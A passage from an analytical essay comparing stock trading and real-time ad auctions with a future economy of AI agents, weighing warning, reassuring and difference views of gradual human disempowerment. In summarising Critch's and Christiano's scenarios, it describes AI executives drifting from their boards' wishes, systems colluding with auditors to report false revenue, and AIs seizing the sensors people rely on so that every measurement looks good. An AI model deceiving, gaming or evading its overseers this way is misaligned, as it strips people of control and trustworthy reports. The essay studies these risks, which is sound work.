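The best of these bids is $1.30, even though it loses more often than it wins.

Many advertisers were unprepared for the change. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020) refers to reports of much lower returns in the new auctions. In 2018 and 2019, Rubicon, AppNexus and Google introduced services that lowered buyers' bids for them. It was odd for the seller's side to offer this, but an advertiser that keeps overpaying may stop bidding. *Bid Shading in The Brave New World of First-Price Auctions* (2020) predicted that exchanges would withdraw the services once the buying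 platforms' own software had matured.

### Models on both sides of the auction

Buying platforms use past auctions to estimate the chance that a bid of, say, $1.30 will win, because there are too many combinations of website, device and time of day to write down the chances by hand. The method depends on how much the exchange reveals. In a closed auction, a bidder learns only whether it won. If a bid of $1.30 lost, the price needed to win was higher, and if it won, that price was no higher than $1.30. From a very large number of such results, a model can estimate the chance of winning at any bid. *An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (2021) does this with a neural network, which can also use the fuller data from open auctions, where every participant learns the lowest bid that would have won.

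After a first-price auction, Google's exchange lets losing bidders find out the winning bid. It lets the winner find out the next-highest bid or the publisher's minimum price, whichever was higher. Each buyer's model therefore learns from rivals' bids, which come from models that are also learning.

Buying platforms also use models to predict clicks and sales, training them on past impressions marked with whether the person clicked. At a click rate of 0.2%, a thousand impressions produce only about two clicks, so the models need huge amounts of data. The Trade Desk is one of the largest independent buying platforms. According to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), each offer of ad space has thousands of data variables, and the company uses AI to value impressions, predict the price needed to win, detect fraud and generate ads. Almost all of its clients use this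 system, according to the remarks. They are a sales pitch to investors, but the academic papers on bidding describe the same kinds of prediction.

On the selling side, learned models can determine which buyers get the chance to bid. Shianifar, Mramor and colleagues (2026), in *Less Traffic, Better Outcomes*, tested such a system on a live Huawei exchange that handles more than 20 billion requests a day. Before the test, fewer than 40% of the requests the exchange forwarded received a bid. For each request, the new system estimates each buyer's chance of bidding and the range of prices the buyer might offer. It is more likely to forward a request to a buyer with a good chance of beating the competition. The model retrains every day on the previous week's data. A second program uses reinforcement learning to adjust how strictly the system filters requests for each buyer.

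Shianifar and colleagues divided the exchange's ad slots into four groups and used the system on one of them. Over the last 14 days of the trial, buyers received 34.2% fewer requests than they otherwise would have, and net revenue was 4.6% higher. In three earlier trials with a single buyer, revenue rose by 24.3% in the first and 15.1% in the second, and barely changed in the third.

In the Dutch regulator's 2022 survey, high-frequency trading firms had not yet adopted reinforcement learning. Huawei's ad exchange uses it to control part of the strategy level, within limits set by staff. They chose the reward, a weighted sum of the highest bid and the revenue per thousand requests, and capped how far the filter could move in one update. The exchange automatically returns to its old settings if revenue, response rates or delays cross preset limits.

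### What the advertiser still decides

In a conventional campaign, the shoe company's marketing staff set a budget, a goal, an audience and perhaps a maximum bid. They also supply the ad and can exclude particular websites. The audience, bid limit and excluded sites are all strategy-level decisions.

The staff need to choose the goal with particular care, because the program optimizes exactly what they specify. If they ask for as many clicks as possible, it will target the people whose clicks cost least, whether or not those people ever buy shoes. A sales goal is usually better, but the program then needs data on who bought what, and it has far fewer examples to learn from.

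Automated campaign products now handle much of advertisers' strategy. In Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+, an advertiser can supply little more than a budget, a goal and some text and pictures. The software decides where the ads appear, who sees them, how much to bid and how to combine the text and pictures, and it can treat the advertiser's description of its customers as a suggestion. The advertiser may not know which audience it is addressing until the results come in.

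IAB and PwC's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026) describes newer tools that can plan campaigns and in some cases run them on their own, including tests with AI agents, but says most of the progress so far has been in agencies' internal work. PubMatic (2026), a selling platform that now also offers tools for buyers, reports that its software has cut campaign setup time by 87%. During some of that time, a person would have looked at the settings.

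The advertiser still controls the budget, but fewer human decisions now lie between the budget and the individual bid.

### Open auctions, private deals and closed platforms

Programmatic advertising is broader than the open auction described so far. IAB (2013) distinguished four kinds of sale, which are still in use under slightly different names:

| Kind of sale | Who can buy | Price | Guaranteed number of impressions |
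|---|---|---|---|
| Open auction | Any buyer that the exchange and publisher accept | Set by auction | No |
| Private marketplace | Invited buyers | Set by auction | No |
| Preferred deal | A chosen buyer | Agreed in advance | No |
| Automated guaranteed | A chosen buyer | Agreed in advance | Yes |

In the last two, people can negotiate the price much as they did before the internet, and software only carries out the agreement. For example, a brand might arrange to buy 10 million impressions on a sports site at $12 CPM. Software would then deliver the ads one by one without estimating what each impression was worth.

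According to The Trade Desk, roughly 90% of such deals have historically never reached a significant volume, because they were set up badly, were hard to fix or performed poorly. The company has an interest in this argument, since its business depends on advertisers letting its software choose among many offers. It also reports that streaming television is moving from guaranteed deals towards bidding.

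On large closed platforms such as Facebook and Google search, the company that owns the ad space also runs the auction, supplies the bidding software that advertisers use and reports how well the ads performed. The Trade Desk and other competitors call these platforms walled gardens. Amazon has one on its shopping site, and both Amazon and Google also take part in the wider market for ad space on other companies' sites.

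An advertiser on a closed platform can compare the price of an ad with the sales it seems to bring in, but must rely on the platform for much of the evidence. In the open market, the advertiser can at least hire a separate company to bid on its behalf and compare several exchanges.

### Requests, auctions and ads sold

Published figures for the size of this market differ by a factor of nearly a hundred, largely because they count different things. Suppose a publisher offers one slot through three exchanges, and each exchange sends bid requests to 20 buying platforms. This produces 60 bid requests and three auctions, after which the ad server makes the final choice and at most one ad appears.

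The word "impressions" can be misleading. PubMatic processed 336.8 trillion of them in 2025, but nearly all must have been offers that never became a sale through the company. Its revenue was $282.9 million, or about 84 cents per million impressions. Even if PubMatic kept only a tenth of what advertisers paid, the average price would have been less than one cent per thousand, and ads commonly sell for hundreds of times as much. In *Exchange Efficiency*, Index Exchange advertises 750 billion requests a day and a million transactions a second. A million a second is 86 billion a day, so even if every transaction were a completed auction, there would be almost nine requests for each.

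| Source | Published figure | Approximate number per day | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shianifar and colleagues | Over 20 billion a day | 20 billion | Requests at Huawei's exchange |
| FTC | Tens of billions a day | Tens of billions | Auctions on some popular exchanges |
| Geoghegan | 178 trillion a year | 490 billion | Uses of RTB in the United States and Europe |
| Index Exchange | 750 billion a day | 750 billion | Requests on one selling platform |
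| PubMatic | 336.8 trillion in 2025 | 920 billion | Offers of ad space on one selling platform |
| The Trade Desk | 20 million a second | 1.7 trillion | Offers of ad space to one buying platform |

The Trade Desk's figure is more than three times Geoghegan's total for two continents, although the company is a single buyer. It operates worldwide and its figure is more recent, but duplication probably also contributes to the gap, since a buying platform connected to many exchanges can receive the same ad slot from several of them. Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter, three FTC commissioners, cite an estimate that RTB systems track and broadcast the average American internet user's activity 747 times a day, or once every 30 seconds online.

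Relatively few of these offers lead to an ad. Shianifar and colleagues sorted Huawei's traffic into three groups by revenue per request. The lowest group made up 96.4% of requests, and only 4.9% of the bids that won Huawei's own auction in this group led to a displayed ad. In the two higher groups, the rate was about 35%. An exchange can't discard the lowest group, though, because its size meant it still brought in 63.5% of net revenue.

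A rough estimate of the number of ads sold is 27 billion impressions a day, or 10 trillion a year. It assumes an average price of $5 per thousand impressions (CPM) and annual spending of $50 billion, which is in the range derived below for US programmatic advertising outside social media. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would be far below the number of offers that PubMatic alone handles.

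A single large exchange holds tens of billions of auctions a day. The number of auctions is the best measure of how often machines set a price without a person, but the number of bid requests better reflects how widely personal data is shared.

### How much money passes through

US internet advertising revenue reached $294.6 billion in 2025, 13.9% more than in 2024, according to IAB and PwC. PwC compiles the figures from companies' own reports and public data, and does not audit them. The total divides as follows:

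| Part of the market, 2025 | Revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic, excluding search | $162.4 billion | 55% |
| Search | $114.2 billion | 39% |
| Non-programmatic, excluding search | $18.0 billion | 6% |

Outside search, programmatic sales account for 90% of revenue. Search ads are also sold in automated auctions, so people still arrange each placement in only a small part of the market. That part shrank by 13.9% in 2025, while programmatic revenue grew by 20.5%.

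On an average day in 2025, $1.1 trillion of shares changed hands, nearly four times what advertisers spend on US internet advertising in a whole year. The two amounts aren't fully comparable, because the same shares can be traded repeatedly and investors, unlike advertisers, can resell what they buy.

The $162.4 billion covers not just RTB but all programmatic advertising, which IAB and PwC define as any machine-based buying and selling of digital ads. This includes private deals, guaranteed sales and the self-service platforms through which companies such as Meta sell their own ad space. The report doesn't break the total down by method, but its other figures can be used to calculate a minimum for social media. Social media brought in $117.7 billion, and non-programmatic revenue outside search was at most $18.0 billion. If none of the social media revenue counts as search, at least $99.7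 billion of the programmatic total came from social media.

That leaves between $44.7 billion and $62.7 billion for all other programmatic advertising, including streaming television, private deals and retailers' own platforms. Social networks sell mainly through their own tools, so open auctions probably account for at most about a fifth of US internet advertising revenue, and perhaps much less.

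The ten largest companies took 84.1% of advertising revenue in 2025, up from 80.8% a year earlier. IAB and PwC attribute their advantage to better data on their own customers, their own measurement systems and the ability to offer advertisers everything in one place. A large part of machine-run advertising therefore takes place inside a few companies' systems, under rules that each company can change on its own.

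## Three views of what these markets are a precedent for

Few authors have argued at length about what stock exchanges and ad auctions are a precedent for. Writers on AI risk tend to mention trading programs only in passing, and ad auctions even less often. The three arguments below are therefore reconstructions, each combining premises from several authors into the strongest case those premises support. Some of those authors would reject the conclusion.

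### The warning view

1. Competition removed people from individual trades and ad purchases.
2. Participants who stayed slow lost their business to faster ones.
3. As machines came to deal mainly with other machines, part of the activity stopped meeting any human need.
4. The same competition will remove people from decisions about strategy, and then about the mandate, once machines can make those decisions too.
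5. No firm can opt out alone without losing its place.

*Conclusion:* the older markets are the first stage of a gradual loss of human control over the economy.

The race for speed on stock exchanges is good evidence that competition removed people from trades and put slower traders at a disadvantage. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, went further in *Book Review* (2016), a discussion of Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*. He wrote that the economy needs people only as labourers, investors and consumers, and that firms can become more efficient by removing them from each role. He added that companies built on algorithmic trading were "already pushing out human investors", and that most consumers were already companies, governments and other organisations.

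Both claims are too strong. Trading programs pushed out human traders, but a pension fund that buys shares through an execution algorithm is still the investor, and the money belongs to its members. Companies buy a great deal from one another, but mostly to make something else. Household spending accounts for most of US GDP.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closest to stating the warning view's conclusion. It retells Critch's production web story and lists high-frequency trading, along with self-driving tractors and warehouse robots, among the present trends that could grow into an economy without people. It also describes trading programs as making millions of stock trades a second. That is too high for the United States, where an average of about 750,000 shares traded per second of the trading day in 2025, and most trades are for more than one share. Critch once worked as an algorithmic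 stock trader at the trading firm Jane Street, but he did not present today's trading programs as the start of his story.

The idea that an economy could drift away from human needs is older than the production web. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch credits Alexander with the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that operate without people and come to disregard human values. Alexander sketched the idea in the 2016 review and developed it in a follow-up post.

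Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses the car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with programs, and each change raises profits. Later, an investment fund run by an algorithm owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If this happens everywhere, the economy can keep growing by the usual measures even though nobody wants anything it makes.

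Alexander thought real markets had begun to drift, and pointed to proposals to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London. Their purpose was to profit from the time signals take to cross the ocean. The cities are about 5,600 kilometres apart, so a signal in a straight optical fibre would take 28 milliseconds to travel between them. If a share becomes cheaper in New York at the same moment as it becomes more expensive in London, a computer on the platform receives both prices after 14 milliseconds, and its orders reach both cities 14 milliseconds later. A computer in New York receives the London price after 28 milliseconds, and its sell order reaches London after 56.

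Alexander wasn't sure whose needs this would serve. Investors might benefit a little if prices in the two cities matched some milliseconds sooner, but that hardly seems to justify a structure in the mid-Atlantic. Alexander also wasn't sure whether there was any limit to how much of an economy could consist of such projects, though one proposal is weak evidence of a trend.

Alexander also suggested how drift could build up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a producer of raw materials from the people it ultimately serves, and each layer's aims are slightly skewed from what the layer below it wants, the hundredth layer's aims could be badly skewed. How badly depends on whether the errors go the same way. If each layer's aims point one degree away from those of the layer below, always in the same direction, the hundredth layer is off by 100 degrees and is working slightly against the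 people at the bottom. If the directions are random, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically about ten degrees (the square root of 100).

Competition could well push the errors in the same direction, for instance towards clicks or whatever else is easiest to measure. But existing chains are short. A saver's money might pass through five or six firms on its way to a matching engine, so an error of one degree at each would add up to six degrees at most.

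The argument for extending the precedent from individual trades to strategy and mandates relies on work about companies in general. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) name two competitive pressures behind the handover of control in the production web. Companies work faster by automating their own operations, and they close deals faster by choosing other automated companies as partners. Google's ad exchange already favours fast partners by sending fewer requests to slow ones.

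*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) predicts a similar change in company boardrooms. Directors may rely on human or algorithmic subordinates as long as they have good-faith reasons to trust them. The paper argues that directors' oversight will become less necessary as machines outperform people at more tasks, including monitoring.

The older markets give only partial support for this step. Programs took over individual trades from people because a delay of microseconds cost money. But a firm loses almost nothing by taking a week to decide whether to trade London shares at all. Competition will remove people from that decision only if programs make it better than people do, and the history of trading floors gives little indication of when that will happen.

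*Virtual Agent Economies* supports the claim that nobody can opt out alone. It examines how easily trouble in a market of AI agents could spread to the human economy. This depends on human choices, but no single participant controls it, so changing it requires collective action. The paper calls high-frequency trading a "critical cautionary tale" because of the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in US share prices in which trading programs played a large part. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often won't be able to oversee them in real time. The paper therefore recommends putting safeguards in place beforehand.

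Its counterpart to HFT, "high-frequency negotiation", would take place between personal AI assistants. In one example, two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Their assistants know how much each person cares about the beach or public transport, and they bid for the booking through a third agent. One assistant may let the other have the booking in return for a payment, which it can spend on its user's other requests. Because everyone wants the best deal, the assistants might bargain faster and faster. Preliminary studies suggest that the more capable assistant usually gets better terms, so people who could afford only a weaker one would lose out. The paper also offers a more hopeful interpretation, in which this computing helps people reach agreements that suit them.

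The right interpretation depends on what the extra speed achieves. Suppose the accommodation is worth $200 to one traveller and $170 to the other. Giving it to the first traveller creates $30 more value than giving it to the second. Once the assistants have found that outcome, further bargaining can change only how the money is divided, just as the race for a stale quote determines only which firm profits from the market maker's loss.

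### The reassuring view

1. The ultimate owners of the firms in these markets are people, and so are the final customers.
2. People who delegate individual decisions can keep the power to change goals, rules and budgets.
3. A firm whose machines faithfully serve its owners has no reason to stop serving them as it gets faster.
4. When machine-run markets failed badly, people were able to step in.

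On this view, delegation has changed how people pursue their goals but not the goals themselves, so people can automate transactions on a vast scale and stay in control.

None of the writers who supply these premises is relaxed about AI. Alexander makes the case about ownership as an objection to the ascended economy. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other customers. Later companies could sell to those companies, but every chain of customers began with a person. Likewise, if one company owns another, which owns a third, a human investor must have funded the first. Alexander concluded, with a question mark, that people should always be the stockholders of last resort.

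A closed loop is the obvious exception. Alexander imagined a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each could sell its whole output to the other, and both could keep expanding without a human customer. But the loop would need financing, and investors have no reason to fund one that returns nothing to them. It would have to arise by accident, as when two pricing programs raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. The programs could raise the price without limit, but the increases earned nothing without a buyer.

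People could also create an owner that isn't human. Alexander's example is a philanthropist who sets up a self-running charity to support mathematical research. If it held 0.1% of the economy's wealth, a fixed preference for mathematics would guide 0.1% of the economy, and human preferences would guide the rest. The argument therefore still holds if some ownership is non-human, as long as that share stays small.

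The reassuring view also requires people to keep the power to intervene, because owning a company isn't the same as controlling it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter objectives, rules and authority. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of ever restoring it, so more automation alone isn't enough. The older markets are nowhere near that point while a marketing director can cut an advertising budget to zero and a legislature can change the rules of an exchange. But the paper adds that individually reasonable decisions could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise those decisions.

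Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), made the best argument that loyal machines would go on serving their owners. In a discussion of Critch's post, he asked why any company in the production web would maximise production if its machines were trying to benefit its shareholders. He argued that a company with loyal machines would also automate, trade with other automated companies and grow as fast as it could, but would then give the proceeds to its shareholders. If things were going wrong, a loyal AI chief executive would tell the board. Christiano noted that people who trade with one another also face competitive pressure, and most of what they make still ends up as things that people want.

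Critch replied that the board would have given up those conversations. In his scenario, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to manage without them. It warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each company drifts a little further from what its owners want. Every board would like all the others to stop skipping the meetings, but they can't make a deal, and Critch mentions antitrust law as an obstacle.

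Christiano thought this simply described a misaligned system. If an AI keeps its board content from day to day while moving ever further from what the board really wants, it has failed in exactly the way alignment research tries to prevent. An aligned system would keep doing what the board wants without constant checking.

Christiano also doubted that firms which care only about growth would have much of an advantage. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, the owner's share of it has changed by a factor of

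*G*^(0.95/0.99 − 1)

For *G* = 10,000 this is about 0.69, so the owner's share falls by just under a third. Christiano's rough estimate was a fall of about half. Either way, the owner is thousands of times richer than before and can easily afford to look after people. Critch answered that the danger lay in many concessions, each too small to alarm anyone. He added that growth-seeking firms might coordinate better with one another because their aims are simpler. Christiano asked for a concrete example of such coordination and was not convinced by the ones offered.

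Critch and Christiano disagree less than it first appears. Both think the story requires machines that partly fail to serve their owners' interests. Critch expects competition to make owners tolerate the failure, while Christiano thinks fixing the machines would remove most of the danger.

The example of trading firms suggests that how much checking slows a company down depends largely on when it happens. A firm whose staff approved each order would lose every race, but staff can review the day's trades after the market closes without delaying any of them. Critch's argument therefore applies mainly to checks that hold up a decision. Checking afterwards is enough when mistakes are small or reversible, as they are for most single trades and ad impressions, but it would be a poor safeguard for a company that builds factories overnight.

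Two other participants in the discussion made points that apply to the older markets. One argued that a handful of powerful governments would step in long before competition between companies killed anyone, since states already regulate companies for much less serious reasons. The other pointed out that a higher share price doesn't necessarily benefit shareholders, because a company can enrich them as investors while harming them as customers or neighbours. For example, a saver's pension fund may own advertising companies that pass around the location of that saver's phone.

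Critch and Russell use the 2010 crash as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, since programs from many firms caused it together. They write that people were able to intervene afterwards and reverse the damage, but that this might not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

Human ownership and continued profits also don't guarantee that people stay in control. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes automated finance systems that invest using forecasts and audits from other AI systems. People can't follow the reasoning, so they judge their financial advisers by whether their accounts grow. Early on, one adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People correct such faults by penalising the systems whenever fraud comes to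 light. This works for years, but it produces machines whose real aim is that nobody ever reports a problem. Eventually the machines take over the sensors and records that people rely on, and people lose control while every measurement still looks excellent. The story assumes that alignment is somewhat harder than Christiano expects. If the story is right about what could happen, a trading firm's healthy profits are weak evidence that its owners control it.

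### The difference view

1. The choices that people have handed to trading and bidding programs are a small part of all economic choices.
2. These programs, like most earlier machines, do narrow tasks.
3. Language-model agents can take on many kinds of task and work out for themselves what to do next.
4. Their behaviour is harder to predict than that of earlier programs.

*Conclusion:* neither the successes nor the failures of the older markets tell us much about an economy of language-model agents.

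Kulveit and colleagues make the first half of this argument, although they are also the main source of the theory behind the warning view. They count trading among the fields where algorithms have taken over only a small amount of decision-making. They say earlier technology either made people more productive or automated specific tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic. A calculator does the sum, but a person has to know which sum is worth doing. AI could increasingly do both, which would leave people without more complex work to move into.

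Kulveit and colleagues don't mean this as comfort, because they fear that AI will end societies' dependence on people. Unlike Christiano, they also think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

A market-making program fits the calculator comparison well because it works out prices and sends orders, while its owners decide whether making markets is worth their money. An automated ad campaign fits less well because the software also handles much of the strategy. Advertising software had begun to do more than narrow tasks, but it had not become a general-purpose agent.

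*Virtual Agent Economies* similarly contrasts AI agents with past inventions. It describes those inventions as inflexible, each raising productivity in one or a few narrow areas, and says AI agents could be "flexible" capital that automates many kinds of mental work across industries. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), on payments between AI agents, argues that agents built on language models shift "the locus of action". A trading signal can be wrong without immediately moving any money, whereas these agents can act on their own plans and coordinate with one another.

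That contrast works for software that advises a person. The paper reports that a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, found that 75% of financial firms were using AI, but only a small share of the uses were fully autonomous. The contrast doesn't distinguish language-model agents from high-frequency programs, which have acted on their own signals for years and can lose money within microseconds. The agents' wider range of actions would be new. A market maker's program can send, change or cancel an order, whereas an agent with a browser and a bank account could respond to the same signal by hiring a lawyer.

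Other authors see more continuity. *Agent Exchange* (2025), a design for a marketplace in which AI agents would offer their services, takes RTB as a model and calls it an early form of automated economic coordination. It acknowledges that ad auctions don't consist of general-purpose agents. The design mostly borrows RTB's short standard messages, strict deadlines and competitive bids. Ad auctions can be a good precedent for how to build such a market even if they are not a precedent for who would control it.

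*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) expects the move from algorithmic to agentic trading to consist mainly of joining up tasks that were previously separate. Most institutions will probably let agents combine signals, prepare orders and analyse completed trades, but not start large trades on their own. The paper warns that if agents had a lot of autonomy and reacted to the same signals, they could amplify one another's reactions, much as algorithms did in earlier episodes. On this view, the older failures would still be useful precedents for at least one kind of danger.

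The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a meeting on 9 February 2026 of a forum whose members come mostly from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities. One working group was studying how AI could speed up the spread of trouble through the financial system. Some members encouraged it to consider whether AI-driven markets posed "novel risks as compared to algorithmic trading more generally". Members also noted an important distinction, that AI brings "non-determinism and scale effects" which traditional deterministic systems don't have. The minutes don't name the members who made these remarks, and the views are the members' own, not the Bank's.

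A deterministic program gives the same output for the same input, so after a bad day its owners can replay the data and find the fault. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. Suppose each decision an agent makes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a serious mistake. A test of 1,000 decisions has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding nothing wrong. If a firm then lets the agent make a million decisions a day, it can expect about 100 of them to be serious mistakes.

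The two kinds of system are less distinct in practice. The Dutch regulator's survey found that many trading programs already contain machine-learning models. The behaviour of these programs can change whenever firms update the models. A deterministic program can also fail on a rare input that no test included. Randomness makes such failures harder to reproduce, but owners of trading programs have long had to deal with unexpected failures.

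The consortium's members described a problem with speed that the older markets already have. They discussed whether agents could decide so quickly that people would struggle to use kill switches, which shut a system down, or circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. Some worried that a kill switch might also stop payments across the financial system. A member of another working group saw an advantage in language models because they can offer a traceable record of their reasoning, which would help people see how a decision was made. Language-model agents could therefore be easier to oversee than older programs in some ways and harder in others.

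### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and each view tends to give its own answer:

| Question | Warning view | Reassuring view | Difference view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the volume of transactions show? | People have already given up a huge number of decisions | One human decision can govern millions of trades or bids, so the count means little | Programs repeat a few kinds of choice very often |
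| Who kept control when the machines failed? | Machines did the damage before anyone could act | People stopped the damage and changed the rules | Stopping a program that only places orders is much easier than stopping a versatile agent |
| Whom do these markets serve? | More and more, the firms that run the machines | Savers, companies and customers | Whoever gains, people still do most of the work and spending in the wider economy |
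| What do language models add? | The same competition reaches strategy and mandates | People delegate more but keep the same powers | New abilities, and behaviour that is harder to predict |

A reader can accept answers from more than one column. People may have kept control of trading and advertising partly because the programs could do little beyond trading and bidding. In that case, the reassuring view would be right that people kept control, and the difference view would be right about why that control might not last.

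## What transaction volume shows about control

In *The second economy*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2011) came close to arguing that if machines make most of the deals, they run the economy. Arthur described a digital economy that was "vast, silent, connected, unseen, and autonomous", in which computers deal with other computers beneath the physical economy. By autonomous, Arthur meant that people may design this economy but take no direct part in running it. It handled tasks such as executing stock trades, checking in airline passengers and dispatching freight, and Arthur wrote that it was "running an awful lot of the economy".

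Arthur estimated the size of the second economy. If digitization adds 2.4% a year to productivity and the labour force stays the same, output doubles in 30 years. By 2025, the second economy would therefore be as large as the physical economy of 1995. This calculation attributes to computers all the extra output they help people produce, so it measures how useful they are rather than how much they control. A spreadsheet may let an accountant check three times as many accounts, but that does not mean it makes two-thirds of her decisions.

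Counting deals has the same weakness, and it also counts the same shares and the same advertising slots several times over.

### Gross and net volume

Suppose a saver sells 1,000 shares, which pass through two market makers to a pension fund:

| Seller | Buyer | Price per share | Value of trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | Market maker A | $50.00 | $50,000 |
| Market maker A | Market maker B | $50.01 | $50,010 |
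| Market maker B | Pension fund | $50.02 | $50,020 |

Gross volume is three trades, 3,000 shares and $150,030. Net volume, the change in long-term ownership, is 1,000 shares. The market makers' programs took part in every trade and filled four of the six buyer and seller roles, so machines dominate any count of deals. But the shares moved because the saver wanted cash and the fund wanted to own the company. The market makers earned $20 between them for making the sale quicker and easier.

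A similar problem arises in national accounts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles them for the US, gives the example of a kayak manufacturer that buys fiberglass, rubber and aluminum. The manufacturer's gross output is its revenue from kayaks, which includes the cost of those materials. Its value added is that revenue minus the cost of the materials and other purchased inputs. Adding up every industry's sales would count the fiberglass at least twice, while adding up value added gives GDP.

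Published trading volumes are gross figures. Cboe's average of $1.1 trillion a day adds up to about $275 trillion over the roughly 250 trading days of 2025. The table compares that total with the industries' incomes, using GDP of $30.8 trillion from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026).

| United States, 2025 | Amount | Relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of shares traded | $275 trillion | 894% |
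| Value added of finance and insurance | $2.4 trillion | 7.9% |
| Value added of the securities and investments industry | $492 billion | 1.6% |
| Internet advertising revenue | $295 billion | 1.0% |
| Programmatic advertising revenue, excluding search | $162 billion | 0.5% |

The securities industry's $492 billion, also from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, covers much more than share trading, including fund management and commodities dealing. Even if all of it came from trading US shares, it would be 18 cents for every $100 traded. Non-bank trading firms earned $30.2 billion from market making in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). That would be about one cent per $100 if it all came from US shares, but some came from other securities.

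These firms made another $84.3 billion from trading and investing their own capital, but not all of this came from fast trading. Sen reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Jane Street, the largest of these firms, had trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025. The rising value of its stakes in private startups, including Anthropic, also added to its profits that year.

Volume is an equally poor guide to changes in control. The value of US shares traded rose by 43% in 2025, while the securities industry's value added rose by 14% and GDP by 5%. It is implausible that machines' control of the economy also grew by 43% that year. Finance and insurance made up 7.6% of US GDP in both 2001 and 2006 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026), close to the 2025 figure, although trading moved almost entirely from people to machines between 2001 and 2025.

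Trading programs could have a lot of influence even if they earn little. A judge who divides an estate, for example, earns a fraction of its value but decides who gets it. Market makers' programs set share prices from moment to moment, and those prices affect how cheaply companies can raise money. In normal conditions, though, a program can't move a price far from what slower investors think the company is worth without offering them a good deal.

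Volume can also understate how much people have delegated. According to Advisor Perspectives, passive funds' share of the money in US mutual and exchange-traded funds has grown from less than 20% in 2006 to 54%. A typical passive fund buys whatever is in an index, in fixed proportions, and trades little. Its rule may determine where billions of dollars stay for years while adding very few trades to the daily total.

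### Auctions, ads and spending

In the earlier example, one ad slot offered through three exchanges produced 60 bid requests and three auctions. If the publisher connects three more exchanges of the same size, the same page view produces 120 requests and six auctions, but still shows only one ad to one reader.

PubMatic processed 336.8 trillion offers in 2025, more than 30 times the rough estimate of 10 trillion ads sold in a year across US programmatic advertising outside social media. That estimate assumed spending of $50 billion, or 0.16% of GDP. All these spending figures measure sales rather than value added, so they overstate the industry's own contribution to GDP. They may still understate its influence, since advertisers hope to affect purchases worth far more than the ads cost.

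In the trial at Huawei's ad exchange, requests fell by about a third after a learning system began choosing who received them. Machines had taken over part of the strategy even as traffic fell, so traffic was a misleading measure of how much had been delegated to them.

### The proposed measures of disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to detect a gradual loss of human influence, which they present as ideas to investigate rather than finished measures. For the economy, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP (separately from the shares of labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and the scale of "unsupervised AI spending". They would also compare the wealth of industries that rely heavily on AI with that of industries centred on people. Outside the economy, they suggest tracking the share of popular content that people create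 and the complexity of legislation, which could indicate whether people can still understand it.

The phrase "unsupervised AI spending" needs a definition. Read loosely, it covers every payment a program makes without a person approving it. Under that definition, trading programs would have set off an alarm by 2010, when the SEC called high-frequency trading a dominant part of the market. Ad auctions would have added to the alarm within a few years. Counting only programs that use machine learning would have delayed the alarm, but the Dutch regulator found machine-learning models in most of the trading programs it surveyed in 2022.

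Transaction volume can't support the warning view's conclusion that disempowerment began in 2010, even though it has been at a warning level since then, because it counts a program that buys a share and resells it a second later the same way as an agent that decides to buy a factory and keep it.

The fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes would have caused no alarm in these markets, because trading and bidding programs don't decide whether their owners merge with a rival, raise capital or stop advertising. This measure more closely reflects who is in charge, but it has two weaknesses.

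A company can give up a great deal of control without AI making any major decision. An advertiser that lets Google's or Meta's software choose its audience, bids and pictures has given up control in many small steps, none of them big enough to be brought to the board.

People can also keep signing decisions they no longer really make, so counting signatures can overstate their control. *Gradual disempowerment*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario that begins with a financial firm whose AI trading systems outcompete human traders. Later, when company boards try to go against their AIs' advice, their share prices plummet because the AIs had the better strategy.

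AI's share of GDP would also have stayed low. National accounts divide value added into pay, taxes and operating surplus, so whatever a trading program earns appears as someone's pay or profit. Even if programs had produced all of the US securities industry's value added, their share would have been 1.6% of GDP in 2025. If the whole industry had stopped paying its staff, labour's share of GDP, which is near 60%, could have fallen by at most 1.6 percentage points.

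### Repairing the spending measure

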